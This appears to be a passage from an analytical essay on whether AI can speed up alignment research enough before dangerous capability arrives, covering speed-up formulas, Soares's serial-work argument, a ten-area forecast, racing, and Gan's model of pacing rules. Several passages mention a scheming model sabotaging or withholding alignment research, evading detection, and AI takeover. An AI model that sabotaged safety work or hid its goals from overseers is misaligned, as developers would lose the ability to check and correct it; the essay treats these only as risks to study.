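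Two projects are a very small sample. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true chance for each paper, both would still fail about half the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. AI companies have since released stronger models. The detailed record of what went wrong is therefore more informative than the two scores.

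Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so differences between the tasks probably explain much of the difference in outcomes. With a reliable score, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best, so it doesn't need to predict well which will work. On the open questions, the agent had to decide which evidence would be convincing and when to abandon an idea. The experiments don't measure how much of W requires this kind of judgment, but the contrast fits Africa's predictions about which tasks AI will automate first.

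### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that extra labour may do little to shorten the most important part of the work. In his example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic figure is 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

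Researchers can work on the four long pieces at the same time, but the project still takes at least 25 years, so they can finish if dangerous AI is 26 years away. Suppose all 900 person-years of divisible work could be completed at once, but doing so would bring dangerous AI two years closer. The researchers would have 90% less labour to do, but would run out of time with a year of work left on the long pieces. The total number of person-years is therefore a poor guide to W, which measures how long the project takes.

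Soares calls this a toy model, but he expects alignment to need a lot of serial work, meaning work whose steps must follow one another. Many people can easily share the work of studying how existing AI systems behave, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may require one person to spend years rebuilding a theory. Soares also thinks fields often grow up around subtly mistaken ideas, which can take a new generation of researchers to replace. In physics, 18 years passed between Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, which undermined the idea that light travels through an "aether", and Einstein's special theory of relativity.

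All of this describes human researchers, but AI might shorten the serial work itself. An AI thinking 17 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in under 18 months. At 30 times human speed, which Redwood considers possible for AIs at the level of top experts, the same thinking would take ten months. New models, which companies release every few months, could also take the place of new generations of researchers.

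The experiments give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. An agent that abandons its best idea after a weak test will only make the same mistake sooner if it runs faster. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could also start new copies of themselves that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to start over with a fresh approach. More capable models may be better at this, so the evidence counts more against relying on present agents for the serial work than against the whole idea.

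Another reply is that alignment may not need such deep conceptual advances. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. More researchers would help with that backlog, but a field with plenty of work to share out can still depend on a few long projects, as in Soares's example.

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a skilled team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, talented newcomers with their own vision pursue a new direction instead of speeding up the people already working. He thought good support and a few close collaborators might make one such researcher about twice as fast.

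Copies of an AI may be better at working together, because they can all adopt the same plan. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But the researchers ran each version only once, and on a task with a clear score. This suggests that sharing results helped the agents, but not that five agents finish five times as fast as one.

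Researchers can improve the odds of success even when their work doesn't combine. If 20 people each try a different approach with an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Twenty copies of the same AI would probably choose similar approaches, so although their similarity helps them cooperate on one project, they would give the developer fewer separate chances.

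### The limit set by slow work

It takes only a little slow work to make the required speed-up much larger. Let s be the share of W that AI cannot accelerate at all. That part takes s × W years. The rest goes a times as fast, so it takes (1 − s) × W / a years. If researchers do one part after the other,

time needed = W × (s + (1 − s) / a).

This is Amdahl's law again, with s now standing for the share of the work that stays slow. To finish within a window of length T, researchers need the accelerated part to go at least

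a = (1 − s) / (T / W − s)

times as fast, provided that s is smaller than T / W. With ten years of work and an 18-month window, T / W is 0.15.

| Share AI cannot accelerate | Time that share takes | Speed-up needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 6.7× |
| 5% | 6 months | 9.5× |
| 10% | 12 months | 18× |
| 14% | About 17 months | 86× |
| 15% | 18 months | No finite speed-up is enough |

If slow work makes up 15% of the total, it fills the whole 18-month window and leaves no time for the rest. The limit would fall to 5% if the window were six months, or if W were 30 years and the window were still 18 months.

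The slow share could come from ordinary things. If people need six months to study an overall safety assessment before they will trust it, that is 5% of ten years' work, and everything else has to go 9.5 times as fast. A single experiment that must run for a year is 10%, and the rest then has to go 18 times as fast. A company that measured only how fast its agents wrote code and ran short experiments could easily miss either delay.

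The required speedup is lower if the slow work can overlap with the rest. Suppose the year-long experiment runs in the background while AI helps with the other nine years of work. Researchers then have the full 18 months for those nine years and need only a 6× speedup. Overlapping doesn't help if they need the experiment's result before they can decide what to do next. People also cannot finish judging an assessment until the evidence for it exists.

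A small speed-up in the slow part of the work can help more than a large one elsewhere. If 15% of the work cannot go any faster, the company fails however much it speeds up the rest. If AI makes that 15% three times as fast, it takes six months instead of 18, and speeding up the rest 8.5× is enough. Better tools for human reviewers, or a short experiment that reliably predicts the result of a long one, could therefore help more than another thousand agents.

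A company can also begin the slow work before the window opens. Suppose it starts the year-long experiment six months early and still has to wait for the result before doing the rest. Only six months of the experiment fall inside the window, and the speed-up needed on the other nine years of work drops from 18× to 9×. Starting a full year early lowers it to 6×. But the company would have to choose which year-long experiments are worth running before AI is good enough to help it choose.

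## When the same AI also brings the danger closer

The required speed-up, W / T, is easy to calculate when the danger threshold arrives on a fixed date. But AI that helps alignment researchers can also help capabilities researchers, and the faster they work, the sooner the threshold arrives. A developer therefore needs to know how much AI speeds up each kind of research.

### Comparing the two speed-ups

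Let D be the number of years AI development would take to get from the usefulness threshold to the danger threshold at today's pace, without AI help. Let c be the capability speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI help than without it. If c is constant, the window lasts

T = D / c.

Researchers finish in time if a × T ≥ W, as before. Replacing T with D / c and dividing both sides by D gives

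a / c ≥ W / D.

The right-hand side, W / D, is the ratio of the alignment work left to the capability work left. If ten years of alignment work remain and dangerous AI is five years away at today's pace, W / D is 2. AI then has to speed up alignment research at least twice as much as capability research.

| Alignment speed-up (a) | Capability speed-up (c) | Length of window | Alignment work done by the end |
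|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 5 years | 5 years |
| 4× | 2× | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 10× | 10× | 6 months | 5 years |
| 20× | 10× | 6 months | 10 years |
| 10× | 20× | 3 months | 2.5 years |

If AI makes both alignment and capabilities research ten times as fast, AI becomes dangerous ten times sooner, and alignment researchers have done only as much work by then as they would have done without it. A 4× speed-up in alignment research is enough if capabilities research speeds up only 2×. A company with a fixed threshold of 10× would wrongly accept the first case and reject the second. In the last row, AI makes alignment research ten times as fast, but researchers make only half the progress they would have made unaided.

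D is different from the gap between milestones that forecasters usually estimate. The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI speeding up its own development, so the gaps in its forecasts are estimates of T. Someone who expects a 12-month window, with capabilities advancing five times as fast as they would without AI, implies that D is five years. Dividing the 12 months by five would count the acceleration twice.

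Both speed-ups will probably change during the window. Researchers then need a high enough average of a / c, but they have to take the average over capability progress instead of calendar time. If x is the capability progress made since the window opened, in years at today's pace, they finish if

∫₀ᴰ (a / c) dx ≥ W.

Suppose dangerous capability is five years of research away at the normal pace, and AI makes the first half of that research go 2.5 times as fast and the second half ten times as fast. The first half then takes a year and the second takes three months. If alignment research goes 7.5 times as fast during the first half and ten times as fast during the second, researchers do 7.5 years of work and then another 2.5, just completing the ten years they need. Three quarters of that progress comes from the first half, even though the alignment speed-up is lower then. When the danger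 date is fixed, a growing speed-up makes the last months the most productive, but this may not hold if capability research is accelerating even faster by then.

The ratio also doesn't account for anything that takes a fixed amount of calendar time. A year-long experiment fits into the 2.5-year window in the table's second row but not into the six-month window in the fourth, although a / c is 2 in both.

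The condition also assumes that nobody holds capabilities back. If a is 4 and c is 10, researchers do only two of the ten years of work. If the company could hold c to 2, the same AI would let them finish. If a developer stops advancing capabilities, c falls to zero, and dangerous capability does not arrive during the pause unless a rival develops it.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes this competition as two feedback loops. In the capability loop, access to more capable AI helps developers make AI even more capable. In the safety loop, safe access to more capable AI improves people's ability to handle it safely. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said that this ability includes risk evaluation, coordination and governance as well as alignment research. The safety loop has to either outpace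 the capability loop or restrain it at every stage. In the ratio condition, outpacing the capability loop raises *a*, and restraining it lowers *c*.

The safety loop may be harder to start because it needs safe access. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model might do good capability research for its developers while withholding or sabotaging alignment research, so c would rise and a would not. Failures in alignment research can also be harder to recover from. If an AI cheats on capability research, the training run may fail and the company starts again, but cheating on alignment research might lead the company to build a scheming AI and never get a second attempt.

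Carlsmith also distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a theory fits the data. In conceptual research, they can only think the argument through. Capability research involves a lot of number-go-up work, though Carlsmith thinks it needs some real science too.

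One reader of his essay extends the comparison, arguing that developers can eventually measure capability progress by revenue or by the world's production of chips and electricity, but can assess alignment only with human judgement, which may be faulty. The reader concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, and that no amount of effort on automating alignment could remove this risk.

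Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks much of alignment research is normal science done under unusually good conditions. Researchers can run experiments quickly, and they can read or change anything inside a model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Experiments could even help with conceptual research. For instance, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how many of them AI reviewers catch. If he is right, the alignment speed-up might start low and catch up later. Whether that is soon enough depends on how far capabilities advance in the meantime.

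### A forecast for ten areas of research

A forecast about which areas will first see a 10× speed-up describes two possible worlds. In one, AI speeds up capability research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research does not speed up much until 2032. In the other, alignment research benefits in 2030 and capability research in 2032.

Which kind of research AI speeds up first matters a great deal. Suppose again that ten years of alignment work and five years of capability work remain at the start of 2030, and that AI makes one kind of research ten times faster while the other continues at its normal pace. If capability research speeds up first, AI becomes dangerous after six months, when researchers have done only six months of alignment work. If alignment research speeds up first, researchers finish it in a year, with four years of capability work still to go.

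To predict the order, the forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five areas of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means AI is expected to speed up the area sooner. The forecaster based these ratings on samples of papers and AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated every area, and the forecaster combined the two sets of ratings, giving the human ratings five thirds the weight of the AI ones.

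The table gives the weight of each factor and the average rating for the five areas on each side.

| What favours automation | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Routine engineering instead of creative insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plentiful data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
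| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

The weighted ratings give each area an overall score.

| Safety area | Score | Capability area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
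| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model carry out tasks. AI control is the study of how to prevent harm even from a scheming model. The forecaster concludes that most areas of capability research will reach 10× before safety research does. The exception is pre-training, which depends heavily on computing power and scores lower than three of the five safety areas.

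The size of the gap depends largely on two factors, clear feedback and labour. Clear feedback alone would put capability research about 1.2 points ahead, but the labour factor reduces that lead by almost 1.1. If the forecaster had given the labour factor twice the weight, the gap between the averages would have been about 0.14 points instead of 1.24. The forecaster acknowledges that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly because they come from only about a week's work.

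The forecaster lists other weaknesses too. A big advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make the order less important. The ratings ignore how well people can divide up the work, where humans would hold it back, what partial automation would do, and whether researchers would move between areas. After publishing, the forecaster accepted a commenter's suggestion for another factor, whether a large amount of mediocre work is useful. A researcher testing control methods can learn from thousands of crude attempts to hide a flaw in a program, but thousands of mediocre ideas about pre-training may be of little use.

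Another commenter argued that capability research will need longer tasks as AI improves. Once AI does well at most week-long tasks, developers may need week-long tests to tell whether a change has improved it, unless they find a quick test that predicts performance on long tasks. The commenter accepts that pre-training already has such a test, and that efficiency researchers can hold capability constant. In other areas, slow tests could reduce c just as AI becomes good at research.

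The commenter expects many areas of alignment research to keep using tasks that take minutes or hours, because researchers already rely on short substitutes for tests too dangerous to run. But if harder alignment failures appear only after an AI has worked for days, longer tasks could slow both kinds of research.

### Putting numbers on the ratio

The forecaster's scores only give an order, so nobody can calculate a / c from 5.21 and 6.45. But the AI Futures Project used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which gives a rough value for c. If W / D is 2, AI would have to make Anthropic's alignment research about 3.4 times as fast. With the low and high estimates of AI's contribution, 1.24× and 2.6×, alignment research would have to be about 2.5 and 5.2 times as fast, respectively.

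Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models can give alignment researchers the same kind of uplift they already give model development. The later experiment on ten known failures only partly answers this, because it measured gains on benchmarks. To convert those gains into a speed-up for alignment research, someone would have to estimate how long people would have taken to make the same progress and how much of the remaining work consists of such problems.

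To find its own ratio, a company would need to measure a and c over the same period and compare each with the pace its researchers would have kept without AI. It would also need to base both on how fast researchers finish whole projects. If alignment researchers write code five times as fast but capability researchers finish whole projects twice as fast, dividing five by two gives 2.5, which may be far too high.

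### How much thinking each step takes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the comparison in terms of returns to labour, meaning how much progress a given amount of thinking produces. He did so in September 2025, in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), an essay defending the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another commenter, habryka, had argued that a company developing AI at full speed would have little chance of getting much alignment work out of its models before it was too late.

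Greenblatt disagreed because he expects each further step in capability to require a very large amount of thinking. While AI systems do that thinking, others can work on alignment. The outcome depends on how much thinking it takes to reach the next capability level, compared with how much it takes to learn how to align a system at that level, starting from knowing how to align the current one.

A simple version of the argument treats all thinking by AI as equally productive. Suppose a capability step takes K years of work by one AI and the matching alignment step takes L, and the company devotes a share q of its AI labour to alignment. Both steps finish together, or alignment finishes first, if

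q / (1 − q) ≥ L / K.

With 5% of the labour on alignment, the left-hand side is 1/19. If the capability step takes 19,000 AI-years, the AIs working on alignment can do 1,000 in the same period. If the alignment step needs 3,000, the company has to raise alignment's share of the labour to about 14%. Making every AI ten times as fast would not help, because both steps would then take a tenth of the time.

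Greenblatt also estimated, as described earlier, that the first AIs handed all safety work might find a lasting solution in about half a year. He thought there was about a 65% chance that AI would improve by three standard deviations in that time, and he assumed that such an AI would take over if the work was unfinished.

But the systems doing the alignment work would improve as well. Greenblatt guessed that a gain of one standard deviation would make the work three times faster, and a gain of two would make it ten times faster. On these assumptions, the work finishes in time unless AI makes the whole improvement in under about two and a half weeks. He thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that things would turn out fine if the first system was aligned, but called the modelling oversimplified. He also said that thinking about some examples had made him expect to end up more worried about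 the risk.

The amount of labour in these estimates is extremely uncertain. habryka pointed out that Greenblatt first spoke of a million AIs working for 100 years each, and then of 100,000 working for 20 years each, which is 50 times less labour. Greenblatt replied that the difference was within his margin of error.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned why alignment should fall behind capability research if the first system is not scheming. He argued that by then capability research will also depend on good judgement about results that are hard to check. Capability researchers get better feedback today mainly because they can work on existing systems while alignment researchers wait for future ones, and Shah expects this difference to shrink.

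Greenblatt answered that making AI good at AI research might not solve every problem that developers must solve before handing over safety work. Feedback could also remain worse for research on scheming, because a scheming model tries to avoid detection. Shah accepted this for research that directly studies what leads models to scheme, but said that researchers can make progress on interpretability, oversight and control without real schemers. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much of the remaining work requires catching a model that is trying to hide its goals.

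Another participant noted that the speed of capability progress and the difficulty of alignment may be linked. If extra thinking produces little progress on capabilities, for instance because small experiments are a poor guide to large systems, it may produce little on alignment for the same reason. Slow capability progress would then give researchers more time but also more work to do. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but suggested that if intelligence has a simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles, capabilities could advance quickly and alignment would be harder.

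### Keeping the share for safety constant

Companies may choose not to put much AI labour into alignment. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* argues that they will probably assign AI researchers as they now assign human ones, almost all to capabilities and a small minority to safety. A leading company whose nearest rival is a few months behind could keep saying it has no AI labour to spare.

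In a reply to that essay, one commenter argues that a small share could still be enough. Suppose a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment when its AI reaches human level. The AI systems doing alignment research become more capable as the problem becomes harder, so alignment might keep pace. The commenter does not claim that it will, and thinks a larger share would make success more likely.

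Keeping pace is not always enough. If a constant share speeds up both kinds of research equally, a / c is 1, and researchers finish in time only if W is no greater than D. With ten years of alignment work and five years of capability work left, they would finish only half of the alignment work in time.

The commenter gives reasons why AI might speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. Safety research seems to be limited more by labour than by computing power, and researchers could in principle solve a large part of the problem through theory alone. Capability researchers need to run more experiments, so AI labour might help them less. Alignment might also have a solution that keeps working as AI improves, and once researchers found it, little further work would be needed. Capability researchers, however, have to keep finding better algorithms.

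Another reader objects that some safety research needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic's interpretability researchers once wrote that finding every feature inside a model with their methods would take much more than training the model did. Safety projects may also be short of computing power partly because companies give them so little. If so, more labour without more chips would not raise a by much.

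A company can raise a / c a lot by shifting a fairly small share of its labour from capabilities to alignment. If alignment's share rises from 5% to 10%, the labour on alignment doubles, while the share on capabilities falls only from 95% to 90%. If progress is proportional to labour, a / c rises by a factor of 2.1. If progress instead grows with the square root of labour, because extra workers increasingly get in each other's way, a / c still rises by a factor of about 1.45.

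### Raising the ratio

Using AI to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research is often called differential acceleration. The ten-area forecaster suggests that a company could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. Suppose each new model raises the speed-up for both kinds of research from 4× to 8×, and capabilities researchers normally take four months to build its successor. If they have to use the old model for the first month, they take four and a half months. Alignment researchers use the new model throughout, so they make an eighth more progress before the successor arrives.

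The forecaster also wants researchers to give more safety problems a clear measure of success, because safety research lags furthest behind in the quality of its feedback. For example, they could train models with known faults and test ways of finding them, or build simulated contests between AI attackers and defenders. Publishing failed experiments and recordings of brainstorming sessions would give AI more examples to learn from. Some of the resulting tools could speed up capability research too, but the forecaster expects safety to gain more.

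A more controversial approach is to train AI in skills that alignment research especially needs. Redwood wants AI to be able to fully automate safety work as early as possible relative to more dangerous milestones, and it hosts a project to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning. Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's strategic competence instead. A more competent AI might recognise that rapid self-improvement was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. But he warns that the same skill would help a misaligned AI take over.

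One critic of these proposals argues that poor judgement on questions without clear answers also holds back capability research. A method for improving that judgement might therefore help capability research too. Training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests, and the simple technique of prompting models to think step by step helped lead to today's reasoning models.

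Both sides could be partly right, because the outcome depends on the ratio between the two speed-ups. Suppose a company starts with speed-ups of 4× for alignment and 2× for capabilities, which is just enough in the standard example. Training for better conceptual reasoning then raises the alignment speed-up to 6×. This is still enough if the capabilities speed-up rises to no more than 3×. At 2.5×, researchers can do 12 years of work before AI becomes dangerous. At 4×, they can do only 7.5 years, which is too little even though alignment research is 50% faster than before.

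The critic also doubts that ability will be the main obstacle. Models may become good at conceptual reasoning as they get more capable in general, while developers still lack good reasons to trust them with alignment research. To the critic, working directly on trust seems just as useful and less likely to speed up capabilities. The critic is not certain that training these skills would do harm, and would reconsider if someone showed that developers can improve a narrow skill in a language model using a method that does not work more broadly. Giving safety researchers more computing power or earlier access to models does not depend on such a demonstration, so those are safer ways to raise the ratio.

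### Racing and the time at each level

Competition between companies or countries can lower the ratio. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suppose for simplicity that racing makes AI development twice as fast at every point. Researchers then have half as long to use the systems at each capability level before better ones replace them. If AI at some level makes alignment research four times as fast, researchers do four years' worth of work with it if it stays at the frontier for a year, but only two if it stays there for six months. The same happens at every other level, so they reach the danger threshold with half as much alignment progress.

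Racing may also reduce the alignment speed-up, because competitors have an incentive to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities. It also makes some safety research less valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there is little point in discovering that a system is unsafe if the developer cannot stop its development or release. Laws, international agreements and institutional changes take time, and AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

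They also present the opposing argument that capable AI gives alignment researchers better systems to study and better assistants, so slower capability progress would slow alignment too. In terms of the ratio, this is a weak argument for racing, because if the alignment speed-up depends on how capable AI is, a slower developer reaches each speed-up later but benefits from it for longer. Alignment research then takes more calendar time, but more of it gets done before AI becomes dangerous.

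The argument for racing is stronger when a rival sets the deadline. Suppose a rival will cross the danger threshold in 18 months whatever a careful developer does, and the careful developer's alignment speed-up starts at 2×. If the speed-up doubles every six months, the developer's researchers do about 10.1 years of work by then. If the developer slows down so that the speed-up doubles only once a year, they do about 5.3. Slowing down alone would nearly halve the developer's alignment progress without delaying the danger, though it could still help if the rival slowed down in response or used the careful developer's research.

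Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should race if it knew for certain that its opponent would. But they consider such certainty implausible, because a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence, and racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

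## A formal model of safety research against a deadline

A developer that slows down to give its alignment researchers more time may not be able to wait long, because a rival could overtake it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how productive safety research must be for a company to keep the risk of catastrophe below a set limit without falling too far behind schedule. The model is similar to the condition a × T ≥ W but more detailed, and most of its numbers come from a set of proposals for slowing down AI development.

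### Four ways to pace AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" AI development, which means controlling how soon companies develop AI above a given level of capability. They asked the US government to support an international effort to work out how to do it. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four tentative options that the United States could adopt on its own:

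- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The simplest version would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
- A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. They might have to use models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
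- A limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk at, say, 1% a month.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government sets up either minimum shares or a lag. It thinks a limit on risk would be best if assessors could judge risk well, since a company could move faster whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe. But the assessors would have to make subjective judgements under pressure from the companies.

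Minimum shares are easier to check, but regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish nearly all the work they do with the safety share. If a company used that share for capability research, its competitors could then copy the results.

To illustrate the limit on risk, the group supposes that if nobody slowed down, AI would take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A limit on risk might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1% a month for each. The group admits that this is an enormously high risk to allow. By comparison, US aviation regulators accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

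The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. The United States could therefore delay for about a year before China caught up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in September 2026. As Gan summarises the argument, slower capability growth could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

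An extra year helps only through the research that people and AI do in it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard of a catastrophe, and a government would have to write its rules before finding out.

### How the model works

Gan models the period between the same two milestones. At full speed, a company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research includes testing and interpretability as well as alignment. The company's total computing power doubles every six months, no matter how the company divides it.

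Capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its speed. Better models also speed it up, and by the end they make it ten times as fast on the same chips. Together, these effects make capability research 28 times as fast after 18 months. The company takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second.

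Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). In the basic model, knowledge never goes out of date, so research on today's AI reduces the hazard from every later system by the same proportion.

State hazard is the danger of having a model in use, and it builds up with every month the company spends at a given capability level. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. It depends on how much capability rises, regardless of how long that takes.

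Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month of use, and moving to its successor adds a 2% chance. If the company takes three months to make the move instead of one, the risk from use rises from 1% to about 3%, while the risk from the move stays the same. Slowing down therefore increases the total risk, unless the company learns enough in the extra two months to offset the increase.

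Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get the overall risk. If the total is H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and a 40% chance to about 0.51.

Gan then uses the AI Futures Project's two percentages to work out how productive safety research would have to be. Gan treats the limit on risk as a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company keeps up its usual safety research and does not increase its computing power. For the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of research at that rate leaves 36% of the later hazard, which reduces H from 1.39 to 0.49. The danger of waiting adds about 0.02.

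Gan calls this the fitted productivity and gives it the value 1. At a productivity of 0.5, researchers would gain half as much knowledge from the same work. The fitted value comes from two of the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's decision to treat the limit on risk as a pause, so it is not a measurement of safety research.

### The least a company would have to learn

A regulator in the model makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the hazard, which Gan sets at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each, close to the AI Futures Project's example. The second is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The company therefore has at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.

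Let M be the ceiling and h(1) the state hazard of the final model before any safety knowledge reduces it. The final model has to come under the ceiling, so

h(1) × e^(−S) ≤ M.

Rearranging this gives the knowledge the company needs by the end:

S ≥ ln(h(1) / M).

In Gan's scenario, the hazard h(1) is 2.82 a month. A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate, and at this rate the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 94%. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach at least 4.05, which means safety research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times.

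If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, that research gets 20 times the usual amount. But Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because the company learns from models already in use. Gan also assumes that the other half grows only with the square root of computing power. Learning is therefore 2.74 times as fast as normal. At that rate, one halving takes 2.94 months instead of about eight, so 5.84 halvings take at least 17.2 months.

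This fits into 30 months at the fitted productivity. The minimum time is inversely proportional to the productivity of safety research, so it exceeds 30 months if productivity is below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57. In that case, the company cannot keep both promises by pausing, slowing down or reordering the work. At a productivity of 0.5, for example, it would need at least 34.4 months, so the government would have to allow more delay, accept a higher ceiling or find a way to make the final model less dangerous.

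At the company's usual pace, 5.84 halvings would take 47 months. To finish in 30 months, it has to learn about 1.57 times as fast as usual, which is one form of the required speed-up. Moving all its computing power to safety would let it learn 2.74 times as fast, which leaves some margin if the research is less productive than expected.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan derives this minimum by assuming that the company spends all 30 months on safety research, which would leave it no computing power for developing AI. The minimum also leaves out step hazard. A company could therefore have a productivity above 0.57 and still be unable to keep both promises.

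Gan also looks for a plan that would definitely work. In what Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the company stops capability research for a year and puts everything into safety. It then follows its original development schedule exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so the research that used to take 50% of it now takes only 12.5%, and the other 87.5% goes to safety.

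Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Development at full pace adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard, so the company needs one more halving than the minimum, 6.84 in all. At a productivity of 0.69, it gets about 2.8 halvings from the first year and four from the 18 months of development. The overall chance of catastrophe is 8% at that productivity and 2% at the fitted productivity.

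Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan works, because Gan has neither found one nor ruled one out.

If the company instead returns to spending 5% on safety after the first year, it needs a productivity of 1.08, which is more than the fitted value. The plan would therefore exceed the ceiling even if the AI Futures Project's guesses were right. In this scenario, a year devoted entirely to safety is not enough unless the company also does a lot of safety research during development.

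### What to do with the extra time

A pause in capability research does not by itself give safety researchers more resources. If the company moves the computing power from capability research to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it sends everything to customers, as in the simplest version of the AI Futures Project's first option, it learns half as fast as usual. Over a year, the first pause halves the hazard about 3.2 times, while the second reduces it by less than half.

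Gan compares several rules at the fitted productivity. All of them delay AI by up to a year, except the one that only moves computing power from customers to safety.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No rule | 75% |
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | 16% |
| Year-long pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | 46% |
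| Year-long pause, with all computing power serving customers | 63% |
| Slowing down only on reaching the ceiling | 65% |
| Using older models for AI research | 68% |

In this scenario, moving computing power to safety without any delay does more good than a year-long pause in which all of it goes to customers. Under the minimum shares that Gan tests, 25% goes to safety and 7.7% to capability research, so the company both learns faster than usual and develops more slowly throughout the period.

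### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late. It criticises constant minimum shares because most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still fairly weak. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous later on, and that time is more valuable then because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

In Gan's basic scenario, a month at the beginning is worth more than a month near the end. The value of a short pause depends on

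learning per month × hazard still to come − hazard of waiting.

At the start, pausing for a month with the usual amount of safety research removes about 0.12 from an H of 1.39, while the wait itself adds only about 0.002. The benefit of pausing shrinks as capability grows, and after month 15.9 such a pause does more harm than good. By then, keeping the current model is dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

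Gan agrees with the AI Futures Project that most of the danger comes late, and puts three quarters of it in the last three months at full speed. But if knowledge keeps its value, researchers can prepare for those months a year earlier, when waiting is much safer. A company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling is too late to do this, and its chance of catastrophe remains about 65%, even though it also delays for a year.

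The argument for waiting is stronger if better AI makes safety research more productive, or if early knowledge becomes less useful as AI changes. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety.

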